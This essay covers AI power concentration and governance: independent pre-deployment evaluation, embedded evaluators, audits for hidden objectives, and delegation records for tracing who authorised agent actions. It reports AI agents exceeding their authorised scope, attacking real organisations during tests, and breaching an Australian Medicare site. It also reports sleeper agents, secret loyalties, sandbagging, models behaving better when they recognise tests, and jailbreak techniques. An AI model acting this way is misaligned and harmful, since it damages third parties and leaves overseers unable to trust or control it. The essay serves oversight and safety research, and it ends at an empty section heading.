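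Frequent changes in which AI developer leads show that rivals could catch up under past conditions. They are weaker evidence that rivals could catch up once AI automated AI research, because the leader could then use its better models to speed up its own research.

Suppose a leading company automates its research L months before its rival does, and then progresses k times as fast as before. When the rival reaches the same point, the leader will be ahead by:

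gap = k × L months of progress at the old pace

Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance of three years' progress in four months, a ninefold speed-up (k = 9). At that speed, a developer with a four-month lead would be three years' worth of progress ahead, though a rival on the same path would still reach each stage only four months later. The gap would be smaller if research soon ran into limits, such as a shortage of chips, or if the rival copied or stole the leader's work.

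How dangerous such a lead was would depend on what the leader could do before others caught up. The lead would have to be large enough to defeat others' defences and last long enough to be useful. Finding weaknesses in an enemy's software might take days, but building factories and a robot army would probably take years. A four-month lead might therefore be enough to carry out a devastating cyberattack but not to take over a country by force.

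The leader could also make a temporary advantage permanent by hacking its rivals, persuading a government to restrict them, or openly spending its profits on chips that its rivals then could not buy. The number of past changes of leader is weak evidence about whether this would happen, because no earlier leader had AI that could do most of its own research.

### Sharing access and control

Some proposals are meant to limit misuse without leaving one actor in control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects a simple choice between open and closed models, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a range of access, from closed services through releases with conditions to weights that anyone can download. For example, a developer could publish a model that translates documents but let only vetted laboratories use one that designs viruses.

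Better technical protection could make wider access safer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that open models allow more independent research and testing, but that researchers know less about how to defend them. The Singapore Consensus calls for reliable ways to make a model "unlearn" dangerous abilities and to trace harmful models after release. If retraining could not easily restore the dangerous abilities, developers could publish more models without helping terrorists.

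80,000 Hours proposes giving several trusted actors, such as Congress and auditors, access to models too dangerous to publish. If a president's staff used an advanced model to plan a surveillance programme, congressional investigators with the same model would be more likely to notice and challenge it. They would also need enough chips to run the model and a right to use it that the president could not withdraw. 80,000 Hours also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that no single country decides who can run the most advanced systems.

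The state may take control of advanced AI before anyone agrees on such arrangements. Leicht's *Locked Down* argues that governments have repeatedly taken control of powerful technologies, and that the US government will not tolerate AI that could threaten its monopoly on force. He points out that officials have considered restrictions on open models and that intelligence agencies are gaining influence over AI policy. Early on, officials can get much of what they want by asking, without a new law, because AI companies depend on the government's goodwill.

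Leicht also thinks the state could keep this control, so he disagrees with those who find the history of the printing press reassuring. Printing spread when no government was strong enough to stop it, and owning a press did not help anyone find other people's presses. Advanced AI, by contrast, needs huge data centres, and a government could use the AI to monitor the chips and software everyone else needs. He acknowledges that governments have sometimes failed to contain a technology, as the United States did when it tried to restrict strong encryption.

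He accepts that some state control is inevitable and justified, and wants to divide it. Civilian agencies would share control with the intelligence services, Congress with the president, and outside organisations with the government. Some of these divisions would protect people better than others. A president who appoints the heads of both a civilian agency and an intelligence agency may be able to control both, but can't dismiss members of Congress. Each body must also be able to act when the others object, or the division will have no effect in practice.

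*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends requiring government AI to follow the law, buying AI tools that help branches of government check one another, and giving citizens timely access to systems that can detect and document abuses. It warns that these safeguards can take years to establish, so governments should begin before AI progress speeds up.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li look for a source of power outside both the state and the AI companies. They propose that people and organizations that produce information form groups to negotiate over how AI companies may use it. The companies train models on work by journalists, researchers, artists and many others, each of whom has little bargaining power alone. Because information costs little to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to companies that can afford to collect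 and process it on a large scale. A newspaper that withheld its archive would barely affect an AI company, but thousands of publishers acting together might win payment, reporting requirements or limits on what the company does with its models.

They argue that open models alone may not spread power, because the best closed models may stay ahead and because making money from an open model can require a lot of capital. Their own proposal would need changes to competition law, which might otherwise treat the bargaining groups as cartels. The groups would also have leverage only while AI companies needed new human data. A company that had already collected enough, or whose models could generate good training data, could refuse to bargain. Collective bargaining would therefore be most effective if people organised while AI companies still needed their data.

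## Independent evaluation before deployment

Somebody has to test how dangerous a model is before its developer publishes it, restricts it or shares it with a few trusted groups. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, developers still do much of this testing themselves. A company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in concluding that it is safe. Outsiders may judge the model more fairly if they have enough access to it, but their findings help only if somebody acts on them.

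### How an evaluation works

An evaluator first chooses a threat and turns it into a claim that a test could disprove. For example, an evaluator can test the claim that a model cannot break into a company's network without human help, but "AI endangers infrastructure" is too vague to test. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports specify the claim, because otherwise readers can't tell what a score means.

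Evaluators need more access than a customer's account, which shows how a model responds but may have filters that hide a dangerous ability. They may ask for a version without filters, the model's written reasoning, its weights, its training data or its checkpoints (versions saved during training). They may also need to talk to staff. When METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic produced in 2025, the company provided unredacted internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

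Evaluators test a capability by trying hard to make the model succeed. Their result is a lower limit on what the model can do, since someone with better tools or more computing power might get more out of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual caps on computing power changed how capable AI agents appeared and how fast they seemed to be improving.

Testing a tendency means finding out what a model does when nobody asks it to cause harm. Rare behaviour is difficult to rule out. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each independent run, the probability that n runs all look safe is:

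P = (1 − p)^n

If a system misbehaved in 1 per cent of runs, 300 test runs would all look safe about 5 per cent of the time. So 300 clean runs are good evidence that the rate is not much above 1 per cent, but a system with a slightly lower rate that performed a million tasks a day would still misbehave thousands of times a day.

Evaluators also test a model's safeguards by attacking them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI retried jailbreaks (inputs that bypass safeguards) from earlier testing and used automated attackers to look for new ones. Passing such tests shows only that the safeguards resist the attacks tried. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

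The developer then compares the results with a threshold, ideally one it set in advance. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. The model had built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a well-protected operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in outside tests, the model improved on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none of the hardest, "Elite" ones. A few impressive successes can therefore put a model over a threshold even if it fails other difficult tests.

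Reaching the threshold meant that OpenAI needed stronger protection against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking unauthorised actions, but it did not prohibit release. Whether those protections are strong enough is partly a matter of judgement. Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them a "capability-control gap", but point out that neither capability nor control has an agreed unit of measurement.

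Finally, the developer usually decides whether to deploy, delay or cancel the model, even when outsiders tested it.

### Four tests of independence

An evaluator can work outside a company and still depend on it. Four questions help to establish how independent an evaluation is:

1. Who pays? An evaluator that lives on a developer's fees may worry about losing the next contract.
2. Who selects the tests? A developer that chooses them can steer evaluators away from a weakness it already knows about.
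3. Who may publish? If the developer can suppress the findings, the public will mostly hear about the good ones.
4. Who can act on the result? A warning prevents nothing if only the developer can delay the model and it decides not to.

The British government funds AISI, which designs its own tests and publishes many of its results, including unfavourable ones. But Anthropic and OpenAI work with it voluntarily, and it can't order either company to hold back a model.

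### Two evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute

In 2026, AISI tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could hack. One set of 95 narrow tasks, at four levels of difficulty, covered skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4.

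AISI also used a simulation called The Last Ones, in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

If the attack's 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at each step 95 per cent of the time would complete the attack in 19 per cent of attempts, while one that succeeded 98 per cent of the time would complete it in 52 per cent. A model that rarely completes such an attack may therefore be only slightly less capable than one that completes it more than half the time. However, a simulated network may be easier to break into than a real one whose staff actively defend it.

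In an evaluation published on 28 September 2026, AISI tested how often a pre-release version of Astra would, unprompted, carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI ran the tests entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unprompted attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

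In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra had behaved better than Sol. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the company said at the launch that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never had. In OpenAI's simulations of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

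Both sets of results could be right. A model may respect the limits of ordinary coding tasks but not those of a difficult hacking exercise. The AISI figure also counts completed attacks, so part of the increase may reflect Astra's greater skill. However, anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was safer than Sol in this respect, which is a strong argument for letting someone other than the developer choose some of the tests.

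OpenAI partly disclosed the problem in Astra's system card, the technical document accompanying the launch. Socket notes that the card described outside evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. OpenAI released the model anyway, with safeguards that AISI had switched off for its test, so the 29.2 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the public version would attack anyone.

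### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Outside evaluators had found a similar fault in Astra, but this did not prevent its release, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of its own tests. The comparison is suggestive but far from conclusive, because the later model may have behaved worse and OpenAI was under more public pressure by then. It does show that a developer will sometimes give up a release on safety grounds, and that the decision was up to OpenAI. The series soon resumed, and by early December Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

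### Why concentration of power is hard to test for

Pre-deployment evaluation works best when the danger comes from the model itself and begins with its release. If testers find that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the developer can withhold it or strengthen its safeguards. Evaluation can also reveal some of the unreliable behaviour that leads to accidents, and some signs that a model might resist control. It offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, because every model might pass its tests while people handed over more and more of their work to AI.

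Another difficulty with concentrated power is that a company may still have access to a model it built and then shelved. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that some of the most severe risks arise during internal deployment, often long before a release. For instance, a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Such a test could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened earlier in development.

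METR has begun to study this period directly. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes METR's finding that models at four leading companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without permission to pursue their own goals.

A model's operator may also be the threat. Suppose a chief executive intends to use his company's best model to plan a coup. Evaluators could establish that the model is good at strategy and follows instructions, but a model that is safe in honest hands might have the same abilities. Its refusals during testing would offer no protection if he could remove them afterward. To detect this danger, evaluators would need to examine the company as well as the model, including who can use the model without filters, who can change its training, and whether anybody would notice. However, the executive might control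 whether evaluators get this information.

Setting a threshold is also hard. A developer can define a dangerous level of hacking ability by listing attacks that a model must not be able to carry out. But how much power a model gives its owner depends partly on what everyone else has. The same model might allow a company to dominate its rivals in March but not in September, after they had caught up. An evaluator would therefore have to keep measuring the company's lead as it changed.

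A secret loyalty is the hardest problem for evaluators to detect, because someone has deliberately hidden it. Finding it early could prevent a coup.

### Searching for hidden objectives

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 but inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Safety training could fail to remove this behaviour. Researchers have since tested whether auditors can discover such behaviour for themselves.

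In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model as a customer might, did not.

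This is encouraging evidence that deep access helps, though four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. The auditors also had advantages they might lack in practice. They were taking part in an exercise, so they had reason to expect to find something, and the training data contained clues. A plotter who controlled a company could withhold that data or edit it before sharing it with auditors.

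AI systems can repeat such audits cheaply but have been less successful at them. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic's researchers had an AI agent investigate the same model. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations.

AISI studied "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to conceal what it can do. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team tried ten detection methods but could not reliably tell which ones they were. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it could produce false alarms.

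*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, describes 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a particular country. The researchers trained the models not to confess when asked, then had AI agents investigate them with different sets of tools. The agents' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to expose than those that had learned it from examples, and extra training against confession made detection harder still. Someone planting a real loyalty would presumably choose the methods that are hardest to detect.

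A clean audit is still some evidence that a model has no secret loyalty. Suppose investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has one, and their audit would find three-quarters of such loyalties without raising false alarms. A clean result lowers the chance to about 3 per cent. That might be low enough for a customer-service chatbot but not for the software that controls an army. Nobody knows the detection rate for a loyalty planted by a capable company, so a clean audit may deserve much less confidence than this.

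### Models that recognise tests

Even a model with no hidden loyalty may mislead its evaluators by behaving better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They trained OpenAI's models to follow written principles against covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule. The model o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across a wide range of tests.

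However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that a lack of it increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests better, and the rate of covert actions in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4 per cent.

Disguising a test from an AI is hard. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had placed an AI agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform and tried to hide where the agent was. The agent still worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator, and reconstructed some of the organisation's past research. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that a model's awareness of being tested limits what it can conclude from its alignment tests.

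Evaluators can read a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, though it might do so without writing that down. They can also examine records of what the model did during real work, which avoids having to disguise a test but reveals harm only after it has begun. Or they can make their tests more realistic, for example by connecting the model to the real internet, but this has itself caused harm.

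### Harm caused by evaluations

On 28 July 2026, AISI gave AI agents a hacking exercise in simulated networks. According to OpenAI, AISI gave them live internet access, so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and disabled the filters against hacking. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. AISI's *Incident Report* calls the behaviour "sustained". AISI tested both models in configurations that the public could not buy, so the incident does not show how often commercial products would do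 this.

AISI had relied partly on the agents to stay within the exercise. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI has since tightened internet access, added monitoring that can flag or stop an action as it happens, and begun redesigning its tests so that containment doesn't depend on a model keeping within its limits. AISI also worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what an agent had left there and notify the people affected.

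Developers have made similar mistakes. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

Giving outside evaluators deeper access also makes each of them a possible target for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. A thief who took an unreleased model from an evaluator could gain the kind of exclusive access that the evaluator was supposed to guard against.

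### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators work inside a company and can study a model during training. In principle, they could notice a dangerous internal deployment or an executive with unusual privileges, neither of which a test of the finished model would reveal.

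By December, Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI towards keeping this promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives the details. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. The evaluators can't see customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers or, in general, the models' architecture. Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share it when there is a strong enough reason.

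Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can compel a bank to change, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let METR set its own priorities within the access the two have agreed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like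 contract work.

Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table applies the four tests of independence to this pilot, METR's work at Anthropic and AISI.

| Test | AISI | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
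|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The British government | METR must not depend on Anthropic financially | OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing costs |
| Who selects the tests? | AISI | METR, with access close to that of a risk assessor on the staff | Transluce, within a scope that OpenAI must agree to widen |
| Who may publish? | AISI | METR, without a veto but with narrow redactions | Transluce, after redactions and with no results on internal-only models |
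| Who can act on the result? | The developer | Anthropic | OpenAI, with a full report to a committee of its foundation's board |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for the risk of concentrated power. If Transluce found something alarming in a model that only OpenAI's staff could use, it could tell the board committee but not the public or a rival. The committee is a useful check on executives, but it would offer little protection if those executives had influence over its members.

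Apollo Research has had the most public difficulty. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced that six of its staff would spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the means of controlling them or their successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for security, feasibility or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots and that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages.

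By 4 December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Nightingale's concern that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls Meinke's account a mischaracterisation. OpenAI had earlier said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

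Altman had therefore still not kept his promise in early December, although OpenAI was giving outsiders more access than before. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. Four months inside the company is a clear improvement. The findings can't be judged yet because Transluce's pilot runs into January 2027 and Apollo's can't finish before March.

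Apollo's right to describe publicly what it was unable to examine has already helped, because outsiders learned of the dispute while they could still press for wider access. A company planning to misuse its own models would be unlikely to grant that right, or even to invite evaluators unless a law required audits. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. None of the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI lets an evaluator block a model's deployment. A veto would make the evaluations much more effective against a reckless or power-seeking developer, but it would also give the evaluators considerable power.

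## Tracing who authorised an action

Evaluators might find nothing wrong with a model that someone later orders to do harm. If a president's staff tell an AI system to freeze opposition politicians' bank accounts, investigators need to know who gave the order and whether that person had the authority to. If ministry officials had carried out the order, investigators could question them. An AI agent may have passed the task to several other agents, so investigators would depend on records.

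Records can also prevent harm if software checks them before it acts. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* distinguishes what a system can do from what it has a right to do. An agent with access to a bank account may be able to empty it, even though the owner only asked it to pay one bill. The report, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation (which develops standards for digital identity), argues that systems act to the limits of their abilities without checks on authority.

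### What the records contain

To trace an action back to a person, investigators need to know:

1. who granted the authority, and what entitled that person to grant it
2. which agent received it
3. what the agent may do, and within what limits
4. when the permission expires
5. whether the agent may delegate to others, and to whom it did
6. what the agent did, and which permission it relied on.

Ordinary logs often don't record who authorised an action. A log may show that an agent moved $4,000 at three o'clock but not whether anyone had allowed it to. Bucci and Lu therefore recommend recording the authority behind each action as well as the action.

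Each agent needs its own identifier, because thousands of copies of the same model may be running for different people. The records must connect each copy to the person or organisation it is working for.

A digital signature shows who issued a permission. The issuer's software uses a secret key to compute the signature from the text of the permission, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key. If someone later changes $1,000 to $9,000 in the text, the check fails. The signature also makes it hard for the issuer to deny having granted the permission, a property engineers call non-repudiation.

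A tamper-evident log protects the records after that. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Changing entry 40 would therefore change its fingerprint and every later one. But someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so an outsider needs to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint for comparison.

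The issuer may also want to revoke a permission before it expires. This works only if systems check that the permission is still valid when the agent acts, not just when it logs in. Even then, an agent may act just as the permission is being revoked, so Bucci and Lu recommend deciding in advance whether such actions may finish.

Finally, an agent that delegates may pass on no more authority than it has. If each permission in a chain sets a limit on the size of a payment, the last agent's real limit is the smallest of them:

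real limit = min(limit 1, limit 2, …, limit n)

### A payment over the limit

Suppose a city housing official authorises agent A to pay repair bills. Agent A delegates the plumbing bills to agent B, which pays a plumber $12,000.

| Record | From | To | What it covers | Expires | Further delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Official | Agent A | Repair bills up to $10,000 each | 30 June | Allowed |
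| 2 | Agent A | Agent B | Plumbing bills up to $4,000 each | 15 June | Not allowed |
| 3 | Agent B | Plumber | Payment of $12,000 on 10 June, under record 2 | | |

Both permissions are valid, since record 2 is narrower than record 1 in every respect, but the payment is not. The department's payment system should have refused it when agent B presented a permission for only $4,000. The records show that agent B exceeded its authority, that neither the official nor agent A had approved such a payment, and that the payment system failed to check the amount.

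If record 2 had given agent B a limit of $15,000, agent A would have been at fault for passing on more authority than it had, and any system that received record 2 should have rejected it. A payment system that checked the whole chain would have applied the $10,000 limit and refused the $12,000 payment, but one that checked only record 2 would have approved it. The official might also have been at fault. If she could approve only $8,000 herself, record 1 was invalid, but investigators could discover this only from a record of her own authority.

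The narrowing rule would not stop agent B from paying the plumber $4,000 three times, or agent A from giving ten agents a limit of $10,000 each. To control total spending, the official would have to set an overall budget, and the payment system would have to count spending by every agent in the chain.

Bucci and Lu say the payment system should refuse to act when it cannot check a permission, for instance because a network is down. This is clearly right for a plumbing bill, which can wait. In a hospital, refusing to release a drug could also do harm, so staff would need a way to take over.

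### What exists and what people have only proposed

Bucci and Lu's draft is at an early stage, and its abstract is still the placeholder "add text here". It sets out requirements without prescribing a technology, and it reports no trials with AI agents. But many of the components already exist. An appendix rates the maturity of these components, including several based on OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another.

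| Technology | What it does | Status according to Bucci and Lu |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth bearer tokens | Give access to whoever holds the token | Very mature and widely used, but thieves can use a leaked token |
| OAuth token exchange | Records who is acting for whom along a chain | Mature |
| OAuth rich authorization requests | State detailed limits, such as those on a payment | Mature |
| Macaroons | Let a holder add restrictions before passing a token on | Well documented but not widely used |
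| Biscuit tokens | Do the same offline, with more detailed conditions | Emerging |

These ratings are evidence that the components work in ordinary software, but not that they would keep AI agents within their authority, which is harder in some ways. A language-model agent decides how to do a task as it goes along, so the person delegating may not know in advance which permissions it will need. The easy solution is to grant too many. If every agent in a chain does this, the last one may have far more authority than the person who started the chain intended.

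Organisations also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions. "Repairs" might include a new kitchen at one company but not at another. If a system can't issue a narrower permission, people may share passwords, so the wrong person appears in the log.

A different proposal would license a whole deployment instead of each action. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, argues that model cards and audits describe AI systems but don't determine whether a system may operate in a particular hospital, port or bank. Under his scheme, assessors would score a deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk settings, a regulator would approve the deployment only if every score reached the threshold for that country and field.

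Suppose the threshold is 70 and a system scores 85, 90, 80, 40 and 95. Its average is 78, but the regulator would reject it because it scored 40 for human control. Where safety is critical, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also meet the threshold, so a score of 75 with an interval from 68 to 82 would fail.

An approved deployment would receive a signed certificate that states its permitted use, conditions and expiry date. A hospital's software could check the certificate automatically, and the regulator could revoke it after a serious incident. The certificate would include a fingerprint of the evidence, so nobody could replace a bad test result without detection.

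Saparning calls his paper a blueprint, and the scoring needs work. He defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet his rule approves systems with high scores, which makes sense only if safer systems score higher. More fundamentally, a signature can prove that an assessor gave a system 85 for alignment, but not that the score is accurate. The certificate would be only as reliable as the evaluations behind it, which struggle to detect hidden loyalties and to assess models that recognise when they are being tested.

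Certificates and delegation records could work together. A certificate might allow a city to use payment agents, while delegation records would show who authorised one of them to pay a plumber.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had been training and testing an experimental model for internal use without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and OpenAI meant it to use published statistics.

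The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then gained access to the Medicare statistics service, where it ran commands and copied internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

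| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials know | 92 |

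OpenAI found the breach in its own records, but took up to 54 days to notice it. It then knew about the breach for at least another 29 days without telling the agency. More detailed logs would not have shortened this second delay.

They might not have shortened the first one either, because OpenAI already had more records than people could read. Kitson (2026) reports in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. A person would need 66 million years to read that much, according to The News' *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, so OpenAI is using AI to help. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations.

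Even a search that finds an incident may miss important details. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. By the end of the month, it was saying that the model had retrieved some. An AI that reads logs may also share the faults of the agents it is checking, or be loyal to the person under investigation. Adding a second reader that the company doesn't control would be safer.

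OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better, but it had no clear duty to report the breach sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

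On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and said they included mandatory reporting. However, the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The published review creates no new duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

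A reporting law would also need to name someone to receive the reports. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for public tip-offs, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. The government had not noticed the breach on its own either, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Signed permissions on the Australian side probably wouldn't have stopped the agent. OpenAI said in its email that the model had used the public reporting page to make the server carry out its instructions, without a private account or password. A system can enforce permissions only where it checks them, and the agent had found a way in that had no check. OpenAI could have added a check on its own side by letting the agent read published pages but blocking it from sending commands to other people's servers.

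### How tracing could fail against powerful people

A perfect record may show only that an authorised person gave an illegitimate order. If a president signs an order for AI-controlled weapons to surround the legislature, the signature will be valid and every delegation of authority may follow the rules. Requiring several people to sign would make such an order harder to give. Without that requirement, the record helps only if a court, a legislature or the public can see it and still has the power to respond. Tracing therefore works better against people who need secrecy than against a ruler whose AI systems are openly loyal to him.

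Delegation records may not show who is behind a secretly loyal model's actions, because the model may need no orders. Suppose a chief executive has a model secretly trained to be loyal to them, and two years later it sabotages the executive's rival while doing a routine job for an unsuspecting customer. The delegation records would lead to the customer. To find the executive, investigators would need equally good records of who changed the model's training data and code.

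A thief can also use a stolen key to sign orders in its owner's name. Non-repudiation then works against the owner, who has to explain a valid signature on an order she never gave. Bucci and Lu prefer tokens that work only for the program that received them. Short expiry times would limit how long a thief could use a stolen token.

The most serious weakness of a log is that the person it should expose may control it. A tamper-evident log can reveal that he changed an entry, if an outsider kept a fingerprint of the log, but it can't reveal an action he never recorded. Other people's records may reveal that action. If a bank received a payment order that is missing from the ministry's log, an auditor who compares the two records will notice. This wouldn't work if the same person controlled both the bank and the ministry, so logs are much more useful while power is still divided.

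Tracing is less useful against catastrophes that don't depend on an unauthorised action. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for advice may not need an AI agent to do anything for him. In gradual disempowerment, people might properly authorise every transfer of work and decisions to AI, so tracing would find no unauthorised action.

### Surveillance of ordinary users

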